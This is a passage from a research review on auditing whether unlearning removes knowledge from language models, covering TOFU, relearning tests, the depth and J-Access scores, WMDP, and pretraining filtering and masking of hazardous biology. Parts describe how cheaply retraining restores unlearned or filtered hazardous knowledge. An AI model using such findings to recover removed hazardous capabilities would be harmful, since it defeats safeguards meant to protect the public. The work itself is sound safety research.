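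No published method appears to meet even the first of these requirements. Logit-lens readings of a person's name usually miss the answer, and Gottesman and Geva's probe estimates how much a model knows without listing the facts. Using entity cells still requires someone to ask the questions. The probe in *Inside-Out* finds facts that questioning misses, but only among answers that someone supplies, and the experiment doesn't link the probe to a component shared by all questions about one entity.

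The comparison would be fairly easy to make. The 200 invented authors in TOFU, the set that Kim and colleagues used, come with a complete list of the facts in the training data, which removes the problem that stopped Cohen and colleagues from measuring coverage. A researcher could train a model on 190 of the authors, question it exhaustively about each author, and separately read whatever component seems to serve as that author's hub. The researcher could then count how many of the listed facts each method found, and use the ten omitted authors to count how many facts each method made up about people absent from the training data.

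## Testing whether unlearned knowledge is gone

To test a verification audit, researchers need cases where they already know the right verdict. They can create such cases with unlearning: they invent a person, train a model on facts about her, try to remove those facts, and check whether the audit detects what is left. The person is invented because nobody knows exactly which facts a model has learned about a real one. Researchers can also train a retain-only model, which is never trained on those facts, to see what an audit finds when the knowledge is truly absent.

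### TOFU's invented authors

The standard test of this kind uses the 200 invented authors that Kim and colleagues used for their transplants. They come from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), for which GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. In a first attempt, GPT-4 chose the details itself and gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and book titles full of words such as "shadows" and "tides". A model could guess such answers without having learned them. For the final version, the researchers fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and supplied varied words for the titles.

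An experimenter trains an existing model on all 200 authors and then applies an unlearning method to 2, 10 or 20 of them. Training the retain-only model takes little compute here, because the experimenter only repeats this short last stage of training without the chosen authors.

Maini and colleagues compare the two models by how strongly each favours right answers over wrong ones. For each question they calculate a truth ratio,

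$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of the right answer, reworded}}$$

with the probabilities adjusted for length. One right answer is that Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is historical fiction, and a wrong one puts "romance" in its place. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones average 0.15, the ratio is 0.25. It should be closer to 1 in a model that has never heard of her. Rewording the right answer prevents a memorised phrase from counting as knowledge.

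The test then compares the ratios from all the forgotten questions with those of the retain-only model. The resulting *p*-value, called forget quality, is low when the two sets of ratios clearly differ. None of the four unlearning methods in the original paper reached 0.05 when removing two authors. Some reached it when removing more authors, but those models had become unusable.

A high *p*-value is still only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the test uses only the models' outputs. Maini and colleagues also cite a proof that auditing unlearning is impossible in some settings, even with a record of the whole training run.

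### Early signs that the facts remain

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, investigated which parts of a model unlearning changes. They took two models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, and removed ten well-known concepts from each. Then they put three kinds of piece from the original model back, five layers at a time: the fixed vectors that MLP neurons write, the neurons' activations and the outputs of attention. The recovery score was

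$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{restored}}}{D_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

where *D* measures how far a model's predictions are from the original's. A score of 1 means full recovery.

Restoring the fixed vectors recovered almost nothing, with scores below 0.001. Restoring attention outputs from the middle layers raised the score above 0.3, and restoring those from the deeper layers raised it above 0.4. Restoring activations and attention together raised it above 0.9, and restoring the activations of the last two or three layers alone was enough to reach 0.8.

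Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changes how a model retrieves knowledge but leaves the stored knowledge intact. The first claim is well supported. The recovery above 0.9 used the unlearned model's own fixed vectors, so those vectors must still work. However, the restored activations came from the original model as it processed the same question, and activations so close to the output may already carry the answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the unlearned model could find the facts by itself.

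Related work looks for traces of a concept in a model's fixed vectors by converting them into scores for words. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) summarises the finding of this work as "parametric knowledge traces" that persist after unlearning. An auditor can read such traces from the weights without choosing a prompt. But a vector that promotes words connected with a concept doesn't necessarily hold any particular fact about it, as Gottesman and Geva's probe showed with the words "Senator" and "Players".

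Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start with a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that it dated from 1949 and that the model had learned this instead. If unlearning really removed the date, the weights afterwards should not differ predictably between the two cases:

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

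Here *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and *I* is the information that one carries about the other. Nobody can calculate *I* for a large model, so Deeb and Roger use a relearning test. They retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and check whether it also recovers others. The two groups of facts must be independent, so that learning one does not help in guessing the other.

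They tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B, retraining on 628 questions and testing on another 157. The questions covered the years of historical events, general academic subjects and hazardous fields. The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both have had the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

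For facts that the model learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions raise the rate a little, but most of the knowledge had clearly survived.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model in a brief extra stage of training. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays answered up to 31.2% correctly after the same retraining, so those two methods may have removed nearly all knowledge of them. Facts taught in a late stage of training may be easier to erase than facts from web pages that the model read early on. This matters for TOFU, which also teaches the model about invented authors in a late stage.

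Deeb and Roger also set up a case where they knew the facts were still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while only the first half of its layers could change, then made it unlearn some of them while only the second half could change. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays, compared with 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. After they retrained the model on some of the unlearned birthdays, its accuracy on the rest rose to 83%.

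If retraining a model on some of the forgotten facts brings back others, those others survived unlearning, provided the two groups are independent. If they don't come back, that doesn't show that they are gone, because the test depends on the forgotten facts having some obstacle in common. Deeb and Roger note that if unlearning hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some might not bring back the others.

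### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues designed the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) to detect hidden knowledge without retraining anything. It compares the unlearned model with the original, which learned everything, and with the retain-only model. The score runs from 0, when the knowledge is intact, to 1, when it is as absent as in the retain-only model.

All three models receive the same question, followed by the right answer one token at a time. The experimenter then patches hidden states into the original model at the positions where it predicts the answer. This reverses the direction of Kim and colleagues' transplants, because the states being tested go into a model that contains the facts and can decode those states.

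In the first stage, the states come from the retain-only model, one layer at a time. If the original model's own state at a layer holds something about the answer that the retain-only state lacks, the swap makes the answer less likely. The drop at layer ℓ, averaged over the answer's tokens, is

$$\Delta_\ell = \text{average of}\left(\log P_{\text{original}} - \log P_{\text{patched}}\right)$$

Layers where the drop is 0.05 or less are left out.

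In the second stage, the states come from the unlearned model. If unlearning erased the knowledge at a layer, its state should do as much damage as the retain-only state did. If the knowledge is intact, it should do almost none. The score is the average share erased, with more weight on layers where the first-stage drop was larger:

$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{(1)} \cdot \text{clip}\!\left(\Delta_\ell^{(2)} / \Delta_\ell^{(1)},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{(1)}}$$

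The numbers in brackets mark the two stages, and "clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

Lee and colleagues report the drops for one answer, "historical fiction", in a model trained to reply "I don't know". Two of the model's layers are enough to show the calculation.

| | Layer 13 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop with the retain-only model's state | 1.299 | 1.713 |
| Drop with the unlearned model's state | 0.299 | 0.436 |
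| Share erased | 0.230 | 0.254 |

At layer 13, the retain-only state cuts the probability of a typical answer token to about 27% of its normal value, while the unlearned state leaves it at about 74%. For these two layers alone, the score would be

$$\frac{1.299 \times 0.230 + 1.713 \times 0.254}{1.299 + 1.713} \approx 0.24$$

The score is 0.209 when all the relevant layers are included, so most of the knowledge was still there. A similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801 for the same answer, which would have led an auditor to conclude that the fact was largely gone. The two scores probably differ because unlearning had moved the hidden states into a form that the prediction head could not decode directly but the original model's later layers could.

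Results from Lee and colleagues largely answer the concern that the score only detects whether a model was derived from the original. The unlearned model is an altered copy of the original, so its states may fit the original better than those of the separately trained retain-only model, regardless of what either model knows. Lee and colleagues also scored separately trained models that had seen no data on some of the 20 forgotten authors but had seen data on the rest. At one billion parameters, the model that had missed two authors scored 0.153, and the one that had missed ten scored 0.496. Both would have scored much higher if separate training alone raised the score.

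### How well the depth score performs

Lee and colleagues compared UDS with 19 other measures of unlearning, using a Llama model with one billion parameters. They tested faithfulness on 60 models, half of which had trained on the forget set. Faithfulness is the chance that a measure correctly ranks two models drawn at random, one from each half. They tested robustness on 150 models unlearned with eight methods, by checking whether each measure stayed stable when they stored the weights less precisely or briefly retrained the models on the forgotten data. For retraining, they compared the change in each model's score with the change in the retain-only model's score under the same treatment. The overall score combines faithfulness and robustness.

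| Measure | What it uses | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | patched hidden states | 0.971 | 0.932 | 0.951 |
| Logit lens | decoded hidden states | 0.927 | 0.879 | 0.902 |
| Extraction strength | how much of the answer the model completes by itself | 0.891 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
| Truth ratio | probabilities of right and wrong answers | 0.947 | 0.379 | 0.542 |
| ROUGE | overlap between the model's answer and the right one | 0.722 | 0.333 | 0.456 |
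| CKA | similarity in how two models arrange their hidden states | 0.648 | 0.026 | 0.051 |

The truth ratio is nearly as faithful as UDS, and it needs no access to the model's internals. It does poorly on robustness because brief retraining makes the model output the right answers again. UDS changes much less, presumably because the knowledge it measures was still in the model before retraining.

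The 0.971 is impressive, but it comes from 60 models that had not undergone unlearning. Each had either learned the forget set or never seen it, which is a clearer difference than an auditor faces after partial removal. Lee and colleagues' suggested boundary of 0.77 between intact and erased knowledge comes from the same 60 models. All the comparisons also use TOFU, which has short factual answers.

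One advantage of UDS is that it scores each question separately. In one model trained to say "I don't know", yes-or-no questions scored 0.624 on average, while questions answered with names, book titles or biographical details all scored below 0.05. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to say "I don't know" changes deeper layers for yes-or-no questions because the phrase is a kind of negation of "yes", whereas it has no connection with a book title. An auditor who asked only yes-or-no questions would have greatly overestimated how thorough the removal was.

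### J-Access and the Jacobian lens

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether traces of knowledge inside a model predict what will happen to the model later. Its audit, J-Access, checks whether a model is close to producing the name of an author it was trained to forget, even when it doesn't output the name.

It relies on the Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced in 2026. The logit lens treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates, whereas the Jacobian lens first translates a middle-layer vector into those of the final layer. To learn the translation for a layer, researchers measure how a tiny change to the vector there would change the model's final vectors, at the same word and at later ones, and average the result over about a thousand texts. This gives one matrix per layer:

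$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}, \qquad \text{word scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the vector at layer ℓ, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and *W<sub>U</sub>* is the matrix that turns a final vector into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those the vector tends to make the model say, now or later. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and the basic version of the lens can find only concepts that fit into a single token.

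Song and colleagues ask questions that point to a forgotten author without giving the name. They keep the questions where the unlearned model's answer contains no part of the name. For each of these, they check whether any part of the name appears among the lens's top ten tokens at least once in a band of middle-to-late layers. The access rate, *A*, is the share of these questions where it does.

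A raw access rate is hard to interpret, because common name parts turn up by chance. The final score therefore places the unlearned model on a scale between the retain-only model and the original, using the same questions for all three:

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

Suppose the name appears for 65% of the questions in the unlearned model, 10% in the retain-only model and 90% in the original. The score is (65 − 10) / (90 − 10), or about 0.69. A score of 0 would mean the name appears as often as in the retain-only model, and a score of 1 would mean it appears as often as in the original.

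This is the median that Song and colleagues found when they audited 398 publicly available models, all unlearned on TOFU. Access was above the retain-only level in 85% of the models, and clearly above it in 73% after correction for the number of models tested. Results differed greatly between unlearning methods.

| Method | What the training does | Models above the retain-only level | Median J-Access |
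|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | makes the true answers less likely than in the original model | 46% | 0.00 |
| IdkDPO | rewards "I don't know" over the true answer | 87% | 0.59 |
| GradDiff | raises the error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 85% | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | works like NPO, without the comparison with the original | 98% | 0.62 |
| AltPO | rewards a made-up alternative over the true answer | 85% | 0.75 |
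| RMU | pushes hidden states towards a random direction | 83% | 0.88 |
| UNDIAL | copies the original's predictions with the true answer's score lowered | 100% | 0.88 |
| IdkNLL | teaches "I don't know" as the answer | 100% | 1.00 |

Scores also varied widely within most methods, so a method's median doesn't reliably predict any one model's score. Even models that behaved alike could have very different scores, so passing a behavioural test is weak evidence that a model has lost the knowledge.

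J-Access and UDS broadly agree. Models with higher J-Access tended to have shallower erasure, with a rank correlation of −0.72. But although UNDIAL models had a median J-Access close to the original model's, one of them had the highest depth score (0.871) among the eight models Lee and colleagues picked to represent the methods. These results don't contradict each other, because one model can differ from its family, but an auditor would still do well to use both tests.

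It is also unclear how closely the lens's readings relate to factual recall. Anthropic reports that once "France" appears among these readings in Claude, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent, much as it could with a shared hub. But Claude could still recall simple facts when researchers blocked these representations. A model may therefore be able to recall facts without them even when the J-Access score is low.

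### It predicts which models recover, but not which facts

Song and colleagues then ran a relearning test on a selection of the 398 models. They retrained each one on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested it on questions about the others. They mainly measured how many training steps a model needed before the right answers about those other authors regained half of their original probability.

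Models with higher J-Access recovered faster, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between the score and the number of steps. The score was worse at predicting how many facts eventually came back (0.35). That correlation rose to 0.45 when the researchers compared only models unlearned with the same method, and to 0.71 when they also counted words from the answers. Among models that had passed a behavioural test of forgetting, the correlation was only 0.18. An auditor would most want a prediction for these models, since the others have already failed the test.

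J-Access could not predict which facts would return after retraining. The researchers paired facts from the same model, one that returned and one that did not, and measured how often J-Access ranked the returning fact higher. The result was 0.504, where chance is 0.5. The best alternative, the answer's probability before retraining, scored 0.582. Adding J-Access to the other predictors improved their result by 0.0002.

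Song and colleagues explain the difference by a common pathway. In their view, unlearning disables a route that the model uses to retrieve all the forgotten facts but leaves the facts in place. They draw here on Hong and colleagues' restoration experiments. Retraining on a few authors reopens the route for all the authors. J-Access would then measure how far unlearning has displaced the route, which is a property of the whole model. The facts that return first would depend on the details of the retraining.

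This would support the general idea of shared retrieval, but it wouldn't help an auditor find Ida Holm's hub. The retraining used some authors and the test used others, so whatever the retraining restored must serve many different people. It would resemble Ferrando and colleagues' general "known entity" direction more than a cell for one entity. To find a hub specific to Holm, researchers would have to retrain a model on her birthplace and check whether it recovered her instrument sooner than other people's instruments.

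### Templates, shifts and chance

The common factor may be the wording of the questions. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) made a Llama 2 model unlearn ten authors from the TOFU dataset and tested whether it could still name an author from a description, such as one born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They retrained the model in two ways, one using other facts about the same authors, including their birthplaces, and the other using questions with the same wording about different authors, whom the model was supposed to remember.

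With all three unlearning methods tested, training on questions with the same wording restored more names than training on further facts about the same authors. With one of the methods, after 50 steps of unlearning, questions with the same wording restored the names after a few updates, while further facts about the same authors never did.

Yoon and colleagues trace this to stock phrases in TOFU's answers, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made these phrases unlikely faster than it did the names. Retraining on any answer with the same phrase brings the phrase back, and the name can then follow. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning for 50 steps, the names did not return, however long they retrained the model.

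Song and colleagues' retraining questions also come from TOFU, so stock phrases could explain much of the recovery they saw. Many facts share these phrases, which would return together, roughly as a common pathway predicts. Repeating the test with reworded retraining questions would help separate the two explanations.

Yoon and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against a hub for a single person than it may seem. Their test questions describe an author and ask for the name, so a component that responds to the name would have nothing to respond to until the model had produced the answer. Asking for the birthplace of a named author would be a fairer test.

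Another explanation is that training moves all of a model's facts in the same direction. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) studied accidental forgetting, in which a model loses old facts as it learns new ones. They taught a model about two groups of invented people, then trained it only on new people whose answers resembled those of the second group. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly returned even though those people were no longer in the training data, and then slowly declined.

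Their explanation starts from a simple memory in which a vector, or key, represents each subject:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

μ is common to all subjects, *e<sub>i</sub>* belongs to subject *i* alone, and α sets how much the keys have in common. When the model corrects an error about one subject, it also moves its internal state for every other subject, by an amount proportional to α. If the new facts all call for similar corrections, these add up to a shift that carries every old fact the same way. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model can no longer read them out correctly. Slower changes to individual facts cause the lasting loss.

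Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the shift, which eliminated the collapse in a transformer trained on the invented biographies. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each change to the weights restored the old facts.

If unlearning causes a similar shift, J-Access could measure the size of that shift, which would explain why the score predicts a model's overall recovery but not which facts recover. This explanation wouldn't require any facts to pass through a special component. However, unlearning methods directly target specific facts, so they may do more damage to individual facts than ordinary training on new facts does.

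Chance may also affect which facts return. Song and colleagues count a fact as restored when the model's answer overlaps with the right one at least half as much as the original model's did. Small random differences in training could put facts near that threshold on either side of it. Retraining the same model several times, with the questions in a different order each time, would show how much this matters. If the same facts returned each time, something in the model that J-Access missed would distinguish them from the rest. If different facts returned, no audit carried out beforehand could have predicted them.

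The evidence for some shared components is better when the same facts are reached through different languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that removing a part of the weights common to several languages made a model forget in all of them, while removing a part specific to one language mainly affected that language. An audit or erasure that reached the common part would cover more than one limited to a single language.

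TOFU may exaggerate how much different people have in common. In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) found that the hidden states for forgotten and retained authors overlap heavily, because all the profiles share a style and a format. In one model, variation was about 329 times larger along the main directions of the background text than along the directions left over for the forgotten authors. Standard tools for finding features therefore damaged the retained authors almost as much as the forgotten ones. Real people appear in many kinds of text, so retraining on one person may do less to bring back knowledge of another.

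### Auditing without a reference model

Both audits are hard to use on a commercial system, mainly because they need a retain-only model. Once the reference models are available, UDS takes about three minutes for a model with 8 billion parameters on one graphics card. Producing the retain-only model is the expensive part, and a company that had one would not need approximate unlearning, because it could release that model instead. Both audits also need the original model, which an outside auditor may not be able to obtain.

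Lee and colleagues partly avoid the need for a retain-only model by dropping the first stage and averaging the damage that the unlearned model's states do in the original model. Across their 150 models, this gave almost the same ranking as the full score, with a rank correlation of 0.994. It would help a company choose the most thorough of several removals. But without a retain-only model, there is no reference score for a model that lacks the facts, so even the best candidate could still hold most of them. J-Access has the same problem because its zero point is the retain-only model's access rate.

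*Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* compares only the original and unlearned models. It trains simple probes to tell from a model's hidden states whether a text belongs to the forget set, and estimates how much of this information the two models share. On TOFU, probes could still identify the forgotten material after every major unlearning method the study tried. The estimate is a lower bound, so the models may share more information than a low value suggests. A high value is a reason for concern, but it shows only that the unlearned model treats the forgotten material differently from other text, which it could do even if it couldn't answer any questions about that material.

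A company could also add pages about a few dozen invented people to its training data, leave out a similar group as controls, and later unlearn the first group together with Ida Holm. The controls would show how the model responds to people it has never read about, without a second training run. If the invented people's facts came back after retraining, the company would have good reason to doubt that Holm's were gone. If they did not come back, that would be weaker evidence that Holm's were gone, because her facts may have appeared on more pages, in more wordings and at a different point in training.

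## Organisms and technologies: when the subject is a field and not a name

TOFU lists every fact about its invented authors and attaches each one to a name, but nobody could do that for an organism or a technology. Knowledge of baker's yeast, for example, includes chemistry, genetics, kitchen routines and the history of brewing, and much of it appears in texts that never use the word "yeast".

The evidence for entity cells hardly covers such subjects. Most of the entities in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* were places or people. The others were 6 organisations and a mixed group of 64, which includes titles such as *Alien* and *Avatar*. The researchers started with countries, cities and well-known people, then chose the rest by popularity. They had no category for organisms or technologies.

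### What a hub for baker's yeast would reach

Suppose a model has a neuron that activates on "baker's yeast" and works as well as the best entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B. Probably only some of the model's knowledge about yeast would depend on that neuron.

| What the model knows | Would a hub at the name reach it? |
|---|---|
| The scientific name is *Saccharomyces cerevisiae* | Probably, if the question says "baker's yeast" |
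| Scientists published the whole genome in 1996 | Only if the hub also responds to "*S. cerevisiae*" and "budding yeast", the names that research papers use |
| Dough rises faster in a warm kitchen | Probably not, if the question mentions only dough |
| Fermentation turns sugar into alcohol and carbon dioxide | Probably not, because this is a general principle that applies to other organisms too |
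| Yeast cells have a nucleus | Perhaps, but the model could also infer it, because yeast is a fungus and fungal cells have nuclei |
| How to bake a loaf | Only in part, because most of the steps are about flour, water, time and heat |

An auditor could look for more hubs, such as ones for "budding yeast", "sourdough" and "fermentation". That would require a list of everything connected with yeast, which the audit was supposed to produce. The extra hubs would also serve other subjects, so an engineer who disabled the fermentation hub might damage what the model knows about wine and yoghurt.

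A field's boundaries are also unclear. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, point out that even a request to forget a public figure leaves open whether the model should also forget that person's actions and works. For yeast, someone would have to decide whether the chemistry of alcohol is part of the field. Tan and Gong add that researchers have no agreed way to measure how much knowledge a model has lost.

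Removal is even harder because a model may be able to infer a deleted fact from others it retains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) gives the example of unlearning that Oxford Properties, a property company, owns a building in Toronto. The model's uncertainty about this fact, measured as entropy, rose from 0.411 to 1.205, and the fact looked forgotten. But the model still had fairly high confidence that Oxford Properties owns a second company and that the second company owns the building. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a stricter goal, deep unlearning, which also requires that the model be unable to infer the fact from what it retains, and notes that TOFU does not test for this. The goal may be unreachable for a whole field. To stop a model from inferring that yeast cells have nuclei, engineers would have to remove either the fact that yeast is a fungus or the fact that fungal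 cells have nuclei.

### A score on a sample of questions

Safety evaluators currently measure a model's knowledge of hazardous fields mainly with tests. The best-known public test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 4,157 multiple-choice questions. The current version has 3,668, according to *ICCU* (2026): 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

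Publishing questions about dangerous facts would spread those facts. WMDP's expert-written questions therefore cover precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge, with anything sensitive removed. A similar test for bread-making that avoided bread itself might cover milling flour, brewing beer and how ovens hold heat.

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows. Inferring a lack of knowledge from a low score is reasonable for an ordinary model, which learns the neighbouring facts and the hazardous ones from much the same literature. The inference is weaker after unlearning, because engineers may have removed only the material that the test covers.

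Some of the questions are also easy to guess. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They made a subset of 868 questions by dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. In another subset, of 1,076 questions, the model rates each answer without being shown the others.

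Four open models scored between 78% and 86% on the biology questions in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). If a model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random, a score of 86% means it knows about 81% of the answers. If its guesses are right as often as the longest-answer rule is, it knows about 74%. Neither figure measures what the model knows beyond the test. Even a full record of its answers would cover only facts that the experts thought to include and considered safe to publish.

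Newer tests are closer to practical work. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 unpublished questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, where every model tested beat the average human score of 40%. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, the same models scored below 42%, the median for 19 scientists with doctorates. *SciHazard* (2026) has 3,000 open-ended questions based on realistic misuse, in 12 disciplines from chemistry to law.

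These tests are a better measure of what someone could do with a model, but they still don't provide a list of what it knows. Finding the error in a protocol takes many facts at once, and the score does not identify them. Developers also still use WMDP. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes WMDP's chemistry questions and cautions that differences in score do not directly establish differences in the ability to cause harm.

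### Giving biology its own place during training

Before training a model, some researchers choose where it will store knowledge of a field, so they don't have to search for the location afterward. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, called selective gradient masking. During training, each text produces a gradient, a set of numbers that determines how much each parameter changes. Setting part of the gradient to zero stops the text from changing the corresponding parameters.

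Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each of its 16 layers, they reserved 1 of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. Training then depended on the article:

- Articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology, 3.7% of the text, could change only the reserved parts.
- For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved parts off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without them.
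- The remaining articles could change every part of the model.

After training, the researchers deleted the reserved parts. The model then needed 350 steps of further training on biology to match an ordinary model, as did a model that had never seen the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. When the researchers instead removed biology from an ordinary model with the unlearning method RMU, the model recovered it in 50 steps. Masking made the model 5% to 6% less efficient at learning everything else.

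The method also works when some of the text is unlabelled, which matters because articles on many other subjects mention biology. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the reserved parts begin to specialise, unlabelled text of the same kind also mostly changes those parts.

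Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used masking instead to test whether biology is hard to remove cleanly because a model's representations of it are entangled with those of other subjects. They trained six models of the same size on Wikipedia and applied masking during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. They confirmed with three statistical measures of the models' final-layer vectors that more masking separated biology further from other topics, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

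This time the researchers did not delete the reserved parts. They applied three standard unlearning methods to all six models, without telling the methods how the models had been trained. They then compared the damage to other knowledge at an equal level of forgetting, the point at which a model's loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so the typical probability had fallen to

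$$e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$$

of its earlier value. The table compares the model trained without masking with the most separated models.

| Method | What it does | Damage to unrelated topics without masking | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | raises the loss on biology and lowers it on other text | about 4 times as high | about 4 times as high |
| WDR | moves the weights away from their old values while training on other text | about 1.3 times as high, within the margin of error | slightly higher, within the margin of error |
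| RMU | pushes internal states for biology towards random directions | about 4 times as high, but very small in all six models | no clear difference |

*What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024) had already found the same link by varying which data a single model should forget, but some of those sets may have been harder to forget for other reasons. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods fixed and changed only the model, which is much better evidence that entanglement causes the damage. They acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties of the models too. The model with 20% masking was an exception to the trend under RMU, where it did about as well as the most separated models.

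This suggests that a biology hub found in an ordinary model would probably be hard to disable without harming neighbouring subjects. A planned location has the further advantage that the auditor knows where it is and can run the same model with it on and off. If an answer gets worse when the reserved parts are off, the model was using them. The auditor would still have to supply the questions and test whether any biology remained elsewhere. The location would also contain biology as Wikipedia's classifier defines it, which may differ from a regulator's definition.

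*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several fields at once. Its 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching off a module left the model about as weak in that field as one that had never seen the data, and gradually turning the module back up restored the ability without affecting general performance. The virology results held up in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible where a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one.

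### Leaving the material out

A developer can also remove hazardous texts before training, which leaves less to verify afterwards. This has a large advantage for a listing audit because a developer can search the training data for a topic, which nobody can yet do with a model's parameters.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which they had removed biology texts related to possible threats. Their stronger filter discarded 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtering did not reduce general abilities, and the filtered models scored near chance on biology questions that did not show the answer options. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, far more than models with safeguards added after training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025)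 reports a separate experiment at Anthropic, in which filtering reduced accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to the chance level while preserving useful abilities.

Filtering individual tokens can be more precise than discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medicine but keep biology this way. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both methods worked better in larger models.

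Filters make mistakes. Shilov and colleagues report that one classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of what it flagged was harmless. Missing labels are a bigger problem. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their data, a filtered model was as good at the unwanted fields as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. Their modular model was as good as an ordinary model 60% of the way through.

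A model can also infer part of what the filter removed. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences but left out all viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, their predictions of the effects of mutations in viral proteins still improved 36% as much as those of unfiltered models, presumably because they had learned general principles from other proteins. A search that finds nothing on a topic in the training data therefore shows that the model was not trained on it, but the model may still be able to infer some of it.

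People can also put the filtered knowledge back. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance of their largest model with at most about $80 of computing, and estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That assumes someone has suitable texts, and O'Brien and colleagues think finding them may be the harder part. Their filtered models could also answer questions about the missing subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

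Filtering suits safety evaluators better than Ida Holm. A developer can decide before training to filter out text about a hazardous field, but Holm is likely to write to the developer only after the model has been trained on text about her. The filtered models may still help to test audits of both kinds. O'Brien and colleagues have released them alongside an unfiltered one, so a researcher who thinks they have found a hub for a field could try the same method on both. If the method also found a working hub in the filtered model, it would be detecting something other than the knowledge that model lacks.

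## Testing whether a model recognises an answer it does not give

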